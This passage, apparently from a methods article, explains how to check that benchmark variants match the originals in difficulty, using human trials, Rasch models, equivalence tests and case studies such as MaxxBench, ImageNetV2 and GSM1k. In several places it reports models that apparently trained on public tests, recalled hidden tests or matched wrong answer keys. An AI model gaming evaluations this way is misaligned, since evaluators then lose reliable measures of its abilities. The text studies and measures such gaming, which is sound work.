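Testers need to get the forms in random order because they learn from the first one. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people 12 problems in each of three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, and varied the order of the versions. People got faster from one version to the next, although only two of them could accurately describe what the versions had in common. Asking testers whether they noticed a similarity therefore doesn't show whether practice helped them. Monster Move was still the hardest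 version and the original Tower the easiest.

Averaging over both orders removes the effect of practice only if practice helps both forms equally. In this experiment, practice on another version made no difference to the original Tower, probably because people already solved it about as fast as they could. Suppose an original takes 6 minutes with or without practice, while its variant takes 12 minutes without practice and 8 with it. The averages are 6 and 10 minutes, a gap of 4 minutes, when the gap without practice is 6. The designer should therefore also compare times from only the form each person saw first.

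The benefit of practice can take a few problems to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had practised on a Move problem did no better on their first attempt at a Change problem, but did better by the third. With agent tasks, someone who has just refunded the lamp may also remember that the answer was a refund. It is safer to give each person half the tasks in one form and the rest in the other, so that nobody sees the same task twice.

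This check needs many human attempts. If people pass about 80% of the tasks, 200 independent attempts at each form give a 95% confidence interval of ±8 percentage points around the measured difference in pass rates. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 500 attempts at each form. That is practical for short customer-service tasks but not for tasks that each take an expert a day.

### Physics problems in a real exam

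A recent study shows that such tests are useful but can show little with few solvers. For *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write banks of physics problems, each with 10 to 48 versions of a problem. One bank is about dragging something across a rough surface, such as a backpack on a road or a sled on ice. The model also generated code that kept the numbers within fixed ranges, and a physicist reviewed every bank.

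Three exams for a class of more than 220 students used 20 of the banks, and each student received one randomly chosen problem from each bank. A statistical test found no significant difference in difficulty between problems from the same bank in 15 of the banks, but found a significant difference in the other five.

The result of 15 banks out of 20 is weaker than it sounds, because each problem had only about 5 to 20 answers. The 15 included the bank in which success rates varied most, a set of 48 problems about a block on a slope. That bank had about five students per problem, too few for the test to distinguish real differences from luck. The students had also practised on the same banks for one to three weeks, which may have evened out the differences.

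Liu and colleagues also had 17 small and medium-sized language models solve 20 banks, 13 of which the students had also attempted. The students' results showed uneven difficulty in three of these 13. The models' results identified two of those three, along with two others that the students' results didn't confirm. Within a bank, the problems that were hard for models were often not the ones hard for students, and the correlation between model and student difficulty was negative in five of the 13 banks. Some of this mismatch may be noise from the small samples, and some banks had diagrams that the models couldn't see.

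The models' written answers were more useful for finding out why a problem was harder. In one problem, a boat coasts 5 metres through water that slows it with a steady force, then stretches a net by 2 metres before it stops. The solver must work out the net's stiffness, and must realise without being told that the water keeps slowing the boat while the net stretches. One model left out the water's force over those 2 metres, an error that gives a stiffness of 187.5 newtons per metre instead of 37.5. Another version, about a ball in a patch of mud, depended on a similar detail, and students also did badly on it.

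In a different bank, about rotating objects, three problems had success rates 20 points below the rest. All three had a thin ring attached at its edge, and the models often mishandled the extra step this requires. The ring's position was therefore a structural feature, though it had looked like one more detail to vary.

A problem about a stunt performer's 15-metre fall didn't specify whether the height was measured to the ground or to the compressed mat. This fault hardly showed in the students' scores. Students asked about it during the exam, and the instructor explained it to the whole class. A designer who runs a human check should record such questions and leave them unanswered, since the agent won't have an instructor to ask.

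### Matching whole sets in ARC-AGI-2

Designers can also use human solvers to match the difficulty of task sets whose tasks have no one-to-one counterparts. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. More than 400 people attempted candidate puzzles in person. For the evaluation sets, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. They divided these into one public set and two unpublished sets that were about equally hard for people.

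The designers hadn't matched the sets this way in the first ARC-AGI, so a lower score on unpublished puzzles could simply have meant those puzzles were harder. Matching averages also takes far fewer solvers per puzzle than comparing individual pairs, because luck on individual puzzles tends to average out over a large set.

### When people and models find different things hard

A more serious objection is that tasks equally hard for people may not be equally hard for an agent. Bercovich points out that a language model can search a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, while an interactive program that people find easy can stop an agent. He describes GPT-5 opening a simple text editor and getting stuck inside it.

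Difficulty for people and for models can differ in either direction. The memory load that slowed people down in Monster Change might matter much less to a model that writes down every arrangement. A person could probably get used to a merged tool within a few minutes, but merging cut one model's score to zero. So a human check can't supply the *a* − *a′* in the score-drop equation for a given agent, and a designer also needs a reference group of models.

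Testing a variant with human solvers is still useful because many faults would affect any solver. If people who have never seen the benchmark can solve the variant with the agent's tools and instructions, the necessary facts are available and the scorer accepts at least some correct solutions. If several of them ask the same question or fail at the same point, the designer can look for a missing fact or an unwritten rule. These people also haven't been trained on the tool names or the simulated customer, which is hard to be sure of for any recent model.

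A difference between the forms is less conclusive. When people find a variant harder, the designer should look for the reason before discarding the variant. A missing fact would hurt the agent too, but a long order number that people mistype probably wouldn't.

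## Measuring difficulty from model results

A designer can compare the difficulty of the shop tasks and the library tasks by running both on several models that have trained on neither. The weaker models might pass half of the shop tasks and the strongest nearly all of them, and each model's pass rate will drop by a different amount on the library tasks. The designer therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the solver's strength to say how much harder the library tasks are.

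### The Rasch model

Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, provides such a measure. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver an ability and each task a difficulty on the same scale:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))**

A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, where a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A pass rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which puts the solver's ability 1.39 logits above the difficulty. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose a zero point, often the average ability.

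The same rise in difficulty costs different solvers different numbers of points. This is the effect of a rise of 0.54 logits:

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 3 |
| 80% | 70% | 10 |
| 50% | 37% | 13 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.8 |

Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead. Suppose the reference models fall from 50% to 37% on the variants and the agent falls from 95% to 85%. The agent loses fewer points, but its drop is 1.21 logits, more than twice the reference models' 0.53. A designer who compared only the points would conclude that the variants' difficulty explained the agent's whole loss.

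The table treats all tasks in a set as equally hard. In a real set, a solver with an 80% average might pass half of the tasks 97% of the time and the other half 63% of the time. If every task became 0.54 logits harder, this solver would lose about 8 points instead of 10. Estimating each task's difficulty is therefore better than converting two averages into logits.

Software estimates model abilities and task difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of passes and failures. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) warns against using a task's failure rate as its difficulty, because difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are. Under the Rasch model, failure rates and fitted difficulties put tasks in the same order if every model has attempted every task, so this matters only when different models have attempted different tasks.

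Richer models also estimate a task's discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can then get different ability estimates, depending on which tasks they failed. All these statistical models usually assume that, once a solver's ability is known, the result on one task doesn't help predict the result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cautions that some AI benchmarks may not meet this condition. An original task and its variant almost certainly don't, because an AI model that misreads the refund rule in the shop will probably misread it in the library too. A designer should therefore analyse the two results as a pair.

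### Linking two forms of a test

If one group of models attempts the originals and another attempts the variants, the difference in pass rates reflects both task difficulty and the groups' ability. Exam boards have the same problem when this year's students take a different exam from last year's. They can solve it by linking the two exams, either through students who take both or through anchor questions that appear unchanged in both.

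Suppose group A passes 80% of the originals and group B passes 68% of the variants, a gap of 0.63 logits. Both groups also attempt the same anchor tasks, of which A passes 70% and B 60%, a gap of 0.44 logits. Since the anchors are identical, that gap must come from ability. Subtracting it leaves 0.19 logits as the extra difficulty of the variants, which would take a solver from 80% to about 77%. (This again treats the tasks within each set as equally hard.)

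The anchors have to be tasks that neither group could have trained on. If group A had trained on them, its ability would look too high, the designer would subtract too much, and the variants would seem easier than they are.

Shared solvers are usually simpler when testing models. A model that keeps no memory between runs doesn't improve on the library tasks by doing the shop tasks first, as a person might. Anchors are useful when a model is no longer available but the designer has its old results, including some on unpublished tasks.

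Leaderboards rarely include the same agents, but they often share models or the software around them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used this overlap in *Agent Psychometrics* to link four coding benchmarks. They treated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its model and one for its software. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, this method predicted the results of new combinations of model and software almost as well as a fit that had included those combinations.

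Adding the numbers assumes that good software helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with particular software. It is already false for the coding agents in *Orchard*, which did far worse outside the software they had trained with. In a test for overfitting, it is safer to run the same model in the same software on both forms.

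Once the difficulties are fixed, a designer can place a new agent on the scale without refitting everything. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) did this for six models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, using difficulties they had estimated from 102 others. They also excluded models related to the six, such as smaller versions, from the 102. A designer should likewise estimate difficulties without the agent under test or models related to it, since related models may share its training data.

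### Tasks that are harder for some models than for others

The Rasch model gives each task the same difficulty for everyone. But a task is sometimes harder for one group than for another of equal ability, which testers call differential item functioning. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket scores might be harder for American pupils than for English pupils who are just as good at arithmetic.

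Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, adapted this idea to translated benchmarks, where the problem stays the same but the language changes. They gave two versions of each question to the same models, rather than one question to two groups. They tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 on a multilingual test of general knowledge. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. For each language, they used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors, and measured how far the difficulty of each remaining question had shifted relative to English.

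On average, translation significantly shifted the difficulty of 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the knowledge questions, with average shifts of 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively. The effect was strongest in Swahili, where 69% of the knowledge questions shifted. Translation changes more than the surface of a question for these models, because they are much more proficient in some languages than others. Moving a task from a shop to a library can also change its difficulty, though to a lesser degree.

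This method is good for finding individual variants with odd results, but it cannot show that a whole set has become harder. The anchors are translated too, so if every question became one logit harder in Swahili, the anchors would become harder by the same amount and the correction would remove the entire change. To measure the average change, a designer needs solvers who answer both versions and a scale whose zero doesn't depend on the variants.

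A question's difficulty also depends on the model's family. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) examined five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five question-answering benchmarks. They rescored the models on the half of the questions that least favoured any family after adjusting for capability, keeping the same mix of topics and difficulty levels. The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that were within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% on random halves with the same mix.

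Zheng and Yang acknowledge that these differences between families might reflect real strengths rather than faulty questions. In either case, a designer who checks variants only on Qwen models and then tests an agent built on Llama has a problem, because the variants could be equally hard for Qwen models but harder for Llama models.

Overfitting is a case of differential item functioning, because an original task is easier for models that trained on it than for equally able models that didn't. The statistics used to detect biased questions can therefore also detect exposure to a task, but they can't show whether bias or exposure caused the difference.

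### Exposed models in the reference group

Comparing models' pass rates on the original tasks and the variants is a circular way to measure the variants' difficulty, because most recent models could have trained on a public benchmark. Suppose the variants are exactly as hard as the originals, and ten models serve as the reference group. Four had no exposure to the benchmark and pass 70% of both versions. The other six trained on the originals, so they pass 80% of those but still only 70% of the variants. The group's average pass rate is 76% on the originals and 70% on the variants, so the designer wrongly concludes that the variants are 6 points too hard.

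If the designer then makes the variants easier until the group's two scores match, an agent with 10 points of overfitting will show a drop of only about 4. This error grows as trainers use the test more widely. If every reference model had gained the same 10 points, the adjustment would hide the agent's overfitting completely.

Fitting a Rasch model doesn't solve this, because a fitted difficulty can absorb other properties of a task, including how familiar it is and how strict its scorer is (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*). The designer has to keep exposed models out of the group from the start.

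### Choosing a reference group

No available group is both certainly unexposed and similar to the agent.

| Reference group | Why it may be unexposed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the test | The designer can ask them and choose the tasks they see | They find different things hard |
| Models trained before publication | The test didn't exist yet | They are older and usually weaker |
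| Models whose developers excluded the test | The developer documents the exclusion | Similar tasks may remain in the training data |

By default, language models that imitate people are a poor substitute for human trials. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, compared simulated pupils with 536 real ones on 15 problems about subtracting fractions. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer like a typical pupil, the rank correlation between the simulated and real difficulties was 0.24 (1 would mean the same order). When they told the model which skills each simulated pupil had mastered, in the proportions found among the real pupils, the correlation rose to 0.90.

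Even then, the typical error in a problem's difficulty was 0.90 logits, enough to turn an 80% pass rate into 62%. Simulated pupils can help sort problems from easy to hard, but a designer who wants two forms to be equally hard needs to know how hard each problem is in absolute terms. The best result also relied on data from the real pupils, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

Models that predate the test's publication are the least likely to have been trained on it, provided that nobody has updated them since. Their training data can still contain the test's source material. For example, if a benchmark is built from old bug reports, a model older than the benchmark may have been trained on the reports and their fixes. Hosted models also become unavailable when companies retire them.

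Older reference models can also bias the estimate of difficulty. Renaming the planning tasks, for example, hurt GPT-4.1 far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A designer who used models like GPT-4.1 as the reference group would conclude that the new names made the tasks very hard, and might excuse a large drop in a newer agent that should have handled them easily. Very weak models are no use as references, because at a pass rate of 2%, a 0.54-logit rise in difficulty lowers the pass rate by less than one percentage point, which is almost impossible to measure.

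The group can include newer models if their developers document that they excluded the test from training. But a filter that removes exact copies of the test leaves in the thousands of similar tasks that a developer may have generated for practice. Excluding the test from the first stage of training also doesn't show whether it was excluded from the later stages, where Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have learned its hidden rules. The designer should ask which stages the exclusion covered and whether it caught paraphrases.

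Wrong answer keys can help screen models for a reference group, because a capable model that hasn't seen the test should usually disagree with them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions and looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely to contradict the key. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the keys they identified as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They say it's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the model had trained on the questions or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either is a good reason to leave the model out of the reference group.

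The best practical choice is probably to use several models from different developers, all as close to the agent's ability as possible, with people as a separate check. If the variants are no harder for either the older models or the newer ones with documented exclusions, the remaining doubts about each group matter less. If the two groups' results differ, that difference is the most useful information, and averaging would hide it.

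### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two forms are equally hard and checks whether the data contradict this. A small experiment rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a designer could make any variant pass by testing it on very few models. An equivalence test instead assumes that the forms differ by at least a certain margin, and the designer has to collect enough data to reject that.

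Suppose the designer decides in advance that 3 percentage points is the largest difference that doesn't matter. A reference model attempts an original and its variant, which gives one pair of results. Pairs in which it passes both or fails both say nothing about which form is harder. If it passes only the original in *b* pairs and only the variant in *c* pairs, out of *n* in total, then

drop = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

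standard error = √((*D* − drop²)/*n*), where *D* = (*b* + *c*)/*n* is the share of pairs that disagree.

The designer then calculates a 90% confidence interval, which is the drop plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. If the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points, the forms count as equivalent. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

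In each of these invented results, 20% of the pairs disagree:

| Pairs | Passed only the original | Passed only the variant | Drop (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7 | 6.0 | −1.3 to 13.3 | No | Not shown |
| 1,900 | 200 | 180 | 1.1 | −0.6 to 2.7 | No | Yes |
| 1,900 | 220 | 160 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 4.8 | Yes | Not shown |
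| 10,000 | 1,100 | 900 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes |

The first experiment shows no significant difference, but the variants could still be 13 points harder. In the last experiment, the variants are almost certainly harder, but by less than the designer agreed would matter.

About 600 pairs give an interval of ±3 points, which fits inside the margin only if the observed drop is almost exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the designer needs about 1,900 pairs if the true difference is zero. If the variants are truly 1 point harder, which would be a very good match, the designer needs about 3,100.

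With separate, equally able groups attempting each form at a pass rate of around 80%, the designer would need about 3,000 attempts per form, compared with 1,900 when attempts are paired. According to Ge and colleagues, an average run of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. At the same price per task, 1,900 pairs, or 3,800 attempts, would cost roughly $2,700 to $3,800. A well-funded designer can afford this once, but perhaps not for every draft.

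The 1,900 pairs can come from just 95 tasks if ten models attempt each task's pair twice. This would support a claim about those ten models and 95 pairs. To claim that further variants made by the same recipe will also be equivalent, the designer needs more tasks, because a few unrepresentative tasks among the 95 could decide the result however often the models repeat them. The designer should also calculate the error for this broader claim from the average drop on each task, because the formula above treats every pair as independent.

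If the agent is much stronger or weaker than the reference group, it is better to set the margin in logits and convert it to points for that agent. A drop of 3 points from 80% is about 0.18 logits. The same drop in logits would lower the score of an agent at 95% by only 1 point and that of an agent at 50% by more than 4.

### Predicting difficulty cheaply

Since a proper equivalence test takes thousands of runs, researchers have looked for ways to estimate difficulty with less computation. Liu and colleagues tried to rank tool schemas from easiest to hardest for each model without running the real tasks. They wrote 36 simple instructions for each schema, such as a request for a single operation. One probe measured the probability the model assigned to the correct calls, and the other ran the instructions and checked whether the model followed the schema's rules.

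| Method | Rank correlation with the full results |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct calls | 0.52 |
| Following the schema on simple instructions | 0.57 |
| 36 real queries | 0.72 |
| 100 real queries | 0.81 |
| 800 real queries | 0.92 |

The probes did not predict task results because following a schema once is different from following it throughout a task. Qwen3-4B handled 97% of the isolated transaction instructions but failed most of the real tasks with that schema. Qwen2.5-32B failed nearly all the isolated instructions but passed 77% of the tasks. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on several schemas, it passed almost every probe, but its results on the real benchmarks hardly improved. Training could also make a new set of tools look easy on probes without making the model much better at real tasks that use them.

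Even the correlation of 0.81 isn't evidence of equal difficulty. Many of these schemas differed by tens of points, so a rough estimate was enough to rank them. With 100 queries and a pass rate of 80%, each score has a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than the 3-point margin. A sample of this size is useful for discarding bad variants before a full test.

Other researchers have tried to predict a task's difficulty from its description, before any agent attempts it. Krsteski and Meyer collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks and fitted a Rasch difficulty to each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote out its reasoning about every task, and smaller models measured how predictable each word of that reasoning was. A predictor that combined these measurements with the task's structure and wording had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the fitted difficulties when it had trained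 on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on a benchmark it hadn't seen.

They also show why AUC, a common measure of such predictions, can make them look too good. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Strong agents succeed more often, so a predictor that uses only the agents' abilities already scores fairly well. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, though neither method can rank tasks within a benchmark by difficulty.

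This matters for Ge and colleagues, who report AUC. On new tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their best predictor scored 0.841, compared with 0.718 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success and 0.945 for a model fitted to all the results. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder related benchmark whose results they had held back entirely, the best score was 0.696, against a baseline of 0.571. So the predictors contain some information about the tasks, but much less than one would infer from the raw scores.

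Ge and colleagues predicted difficulty better when they included the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code as well as the instructions. The added information helps when choosing new tasks from other fields, but it is a weakness for matched variants such as the lamp task and the library task, which have the same solution structure and nearly the same tests. A predictor that relies on these similarities will give both tasks the same predicted difficulty, even if every model does worse on the library task because of the word "library".

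Krsteski and Meyer suggest also using a predictor to find tasks whose actual difficulty is surprising. They give two examples, both SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had audited. One lacked necessary information and was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The other showed signs of contamination and was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Both errors are in the expected direction, but with a correlation of about 0.4, the typical error would be around 0.9 standard deviations. The second task's error is therefore not unusual, and a designer who flagged every task with an error at least that large would flag a large share of the benchmark.

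A few runs can also place a new agent on an existing scale. Ge and colleagues start with the ability they predict from the agent's model and software, then repeatedly choose the most informative task, which is one the agent seems likely to pass about half the time. The starting estimate was off by 0.79 logits on average, and choosing tasks at random took about ten runs to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, random selection was as accurate as their method. Their method saves runs when measuring ability, but it needs accurate task difficulties. If the difficulties come from exposed models, their errors carry over to the agent's ability estimate.

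### Equally hard for whom?

The reference group's average drop can be close to zero even when individual models' scores change. Suppose six reference models with similar pass rates attempt both forms many times, and their scores fall by 3, 2, 1, 0, −2 and −4 points, where a negative number is a gain. The average drop is zero. If the six are a fair sample of similar models, a 90% interval for the average runs from about −2 to +2 points, which is within the 3-point margin.

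The agent is a single model, however, and the 90% range for a seventh model from the same population is about −6 to +6 points. That range includes the variation between models as well as the uncertainty in the average. If the differences between the six models are real, running them more often won't narrow it much, but the designer can try to find out why they differ. For example, if the three that lost points all come from one developer, the new wording may clash with a convention in that developer's training data, and a different mapping might suit all six.

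Anyone claiming equal difficulty therefore has to name the models, software and run limits the claim is based on, and report the range for a single new model alongside the interval for the average. In this example, the two forms passed the equivalence test, but a 5-point drop on the variants would still be within the range for an unexposed model.

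## Reading a score drop

A reference group that has attempted both forms of a test lets the designer correct the agent's drop for a change in difficulty. The correction is a subtraction of pass rates:

**difference in drops = (agent's original − agent's variant) − (group's original − group's variant)**

Economists call this a difference-in-differences and use it, for example, to compare how employment changed in a region that raised its minimum wage and in a neighbouring region that didn't. Here it works if the agent's score would have dropped as much as the reference group's without exposure to the public test. The change in difficulty then cancels out, and the remaining difference is due to overfitting and chance.

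When Gu and colleagues renamed the actions, they tested the same model, Qwen3-8B, from before and after its training. On the science tasks, the trained model lost 22.9 points under the new names and the untrained one lost 7.1, a difference of 15.8. On the household tasks, the trained model lost 14 points but the untrained one gained 3.5, so the effect of training was 17.5 points, more than the trained model's loss alone would suggest. Outside testers rarely have a copy of the agent from before its training, so they have to compare it with other models, which may react differently to the change.

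### Would the agent have lost as much?

One way to test the equal-loss assumption is to treat each reference model in turn as the one suspected of overfitting and subtract the average drop of the others from its own. For the six reference models whose drops ranged from 3 to −4 points and averaged zero, the differences run from +3.6 to −4.8, although none of them has overfitted. An agent with a difference of 4 points would hardly stand out from this group.

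A small group also limits what the agent's rank can show. With six reference models, an agent no different from them would still have the largest drop one time in seven. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 reference models. A drop far larger than all the others is stronger evidence than rank alone, but how much stronger depends on a guess about how widely drops can vary among unexposed models.

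The designer should also check whether the size of the drop depends on a model's ability, as it did when Corrêa and colleagues renamed their planning tasks. If it does, it is better to plot each reference model's drop against its ability and use the plot to estimate the drop expected at the agent's level. This estimate becomes guesswork if the agent is stronger than every reference model.

The most direct test is to write new, unpublished tasks in the style of the public ones and make variants of them by the same recipe. Nobody can have memorised the new originals, so the agent and the reference group should lose the same number of points on the variants. If the agent still loses 6 points more than the group, it copes worse with this kind of change, and the designer should not count those 6 points as overfitting to the public test.

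### Uncertainty over tasks and runs

Four runs on each of 89 tasks make 356 runs, but they carry less information than 356 runs on different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to pass or fail together. The designer should therefore calculate the difference in drops for each task and treat the tasks as the sample. With four invented tasks, it looks like this:

| Task | Agent, original | Agent, variant | Reference, original | Reference, variant | Difference (points) |
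|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a lamp | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | +50 |
| Change an address | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 |
| Cancel an order | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | +25 |
| Replace a part | 1/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | −50 |

The average is 6.25 points. The standard error is 21 points, which is the standard deviation of the last column (43 points) divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 89 tasks and the same spread, it would be 4.5 points. The standard error already includes random variation between runs, because that variation adds to the spread between tasks.

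More runs reduce only that luck, while more tasks also reduce the error from having picked unusual tasks. Suppose the true difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a typical run passes 80% of the time. With 89 tasks and two runs of each form by each model, the standard error is about 6.6 points. Eight runs bring it down to 4.0. For the same number of runs, the designer could have four times as many tasks with two runs each, and the error would be 3.3. (Writing the extra tasks isn't free, of course.)

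If there are several reference models, the choice of models adds its own error. To include that error, the designer can draw tasks and, separately, reference models at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of a task together, and then recalculate the difference. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. With only three or four reference models, the interval will probably be too narrow.

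### MaxxBench

DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, has 113 programming tasks from 91 open-source projects in five languages. According to Epoch AI, its tasks are original and their solutions were never merged into the projects, so a model can't have picked up an answer from a project's later history. Agents work without internet access, and a hand-written program checks how the finished code behaves. These precautions keep agents from looking up answers and limit accidental leaks, but they can't stop a developer from training a model on the tasks after publication.

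Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench in October 2026. They changed the requirements or the starting code in 89 DeepSWE tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change, for instance, requires lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*:

| Model | DeepSWE (%) | MaxxBench (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (logits) |
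|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8 | 62.5 | 13.3 | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8 | 68.0 | 15.8 | 0.89 |

They say that frontier models "may overfit to specific benchmarks". That is possible, but the two drops differ by only 2.5 points, or 0.26 logits, and a shared rise in difficulty could explain most of each drop.

If the modified tasks were 0.63 logits harder for every model, that would account for DeepSeek's whole drop. It would also lower Kimi's score from 83.8% to about 73.3%, assuming all the tasks are equally hard. Kimi actually scored 68.0%, so 5.3 points of its loss are unexplained, rather than the 2.5 points left when the two models' drops are compared in percentage points.

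Even 5.3 points could easily be due to chance. Qin and colleagues used four runs per task on DeepSWE and two on MaxxBench. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 8 to 24 points for Kimi's drop and about 5 to 22 for DeepSeek's, so both drops are probably real. But the interval for the difference between them would be −9 to +14 points, and reliably detecting a true difference of 2.5 points would take around 43 times as much data. These figures are rough because a proper calculation needs the results for each task.

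DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash isn't a clean reference model either, because its developer may also have practised on DeepSWE.

Qin and colleagues report no intervals and no check on whether the modified tasks are as hard as the originals, and they don't mention such a check in their account of Lo and Lo's work. Updating the reference solutions helps keep a task solvable, but the task can still become harder. A new requirement is a structural change. An agent has to notice the rule about lowercase filenames and apply it to every file, perhaps against the project's convention. An agent that has never seen DeepSWE could also miss the rule.

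Missing runs could also distort the comparison. Qin and colleagues counted only runs that the benchmark's checking program scored. If more runs crashed or timed out without a score on one form than on the other, excluding them would change the measured drop. The team ran both forms in the same software, which makes a large imbalance less likely, but a report should give the number of missing runs for each form.

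A tester could learn more from the failed runs than from the totals by running each solution that failed a MaxxBench task against the original DeepSWE tests. If a solution passes those, the agent solved the old task instead of the new one. A model that overlooks new requirements would produce the same result, so the tester would have to count how often unexposed models make this mistake. Running Kimi K3 on both forms would also help, because it showed far fewer signs of recalling hidden tests.

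### ImageNetV2 and its harder images

The best-known argument over a score drop concerns ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. For years, researchers chose between image classifiers by their scores on the same two test sets. Choosing this way repeatedly can cause overfitting even if nobody trains on the test images, because some of the chosen models scored highest by luck on those particular images.

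To measure how much image classifiers had overfit to the CIFAR-10 test set, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), following the original method as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on the new images. A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on a new ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2.

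Recht and colleagues found that models with higher original scores lost less on the new tests, and the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on ImageNetV2. Overfitting from repeatedly selecting models on the same test should instead hurt the newest models most, since they come after the most rounds of selection. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers performed poorly under even small changes.

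A uniform rise in difficulty, measured in logits, would produce this pattern, because the strongest models would lose the fewest points, widening their lead. But the comparison can't rule out overfitting that all the models shared, because they all came from a field that had used the same test sets, and there was no unexposed group for comparison.

The harder images seem to have entered the new test through the step meant to exclude them. Recht and colleagues showed candidate images to online workers and recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They then chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the originals. With only about ten workers per image, the frequencies were noisy. An ambiguous image could get eight votes out of ten by luck, and because the pool contained many ambiguous images, a good number got in this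 way.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) describes a second round of votes on both sets. The new images had selection frequencies about 5 points lower than the old ones, although the two sets had looked alike in the first round. After a correction for this bias, about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So roughly two thirds of the drop occurred because the new images were harder. The rest could come from overfitting or from another difference between the sets that selection frequency doesn't measure.

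Designers of agent tests can make the same mistake. Suppose reference models pass the original tasks 80% of the time. A designer drafts many variants, half of them as easy as the originals and half with a true pass rate of 50%. She runs each draft ten times and keeps those with exactly eight passes. About 13% of the kept variants are hard ones that passed eight times by chance, so the average true pass rate of the set is 76%, below the 80% she observed. If four fifths of the drafts had been hard, the average would be 69%.

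An agent that has not overfit would then appear to lose between 4 and 11 points. Selecting variants with one batch of runs and measuring their difficulty with another corrects this.

### GSM1k

The evidence for overfitting is better in mathematics. GSM8K, the public set of school math problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on, had been widely used for several years by 2024. That year, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems in the same style. They called the new set GSM1k and did not publish it, so no model could have trained on it.

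The new problems weren't rewordings of old ones, so the two sets could match in difficulty only on average. Zhang and colleagues compared the sets by how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took, and how large the answers were. Comparing answer sizes guards against the fault in GSM-Symbolic. But as with the monster puzzles, problems with matching features can still differ in difficulty.

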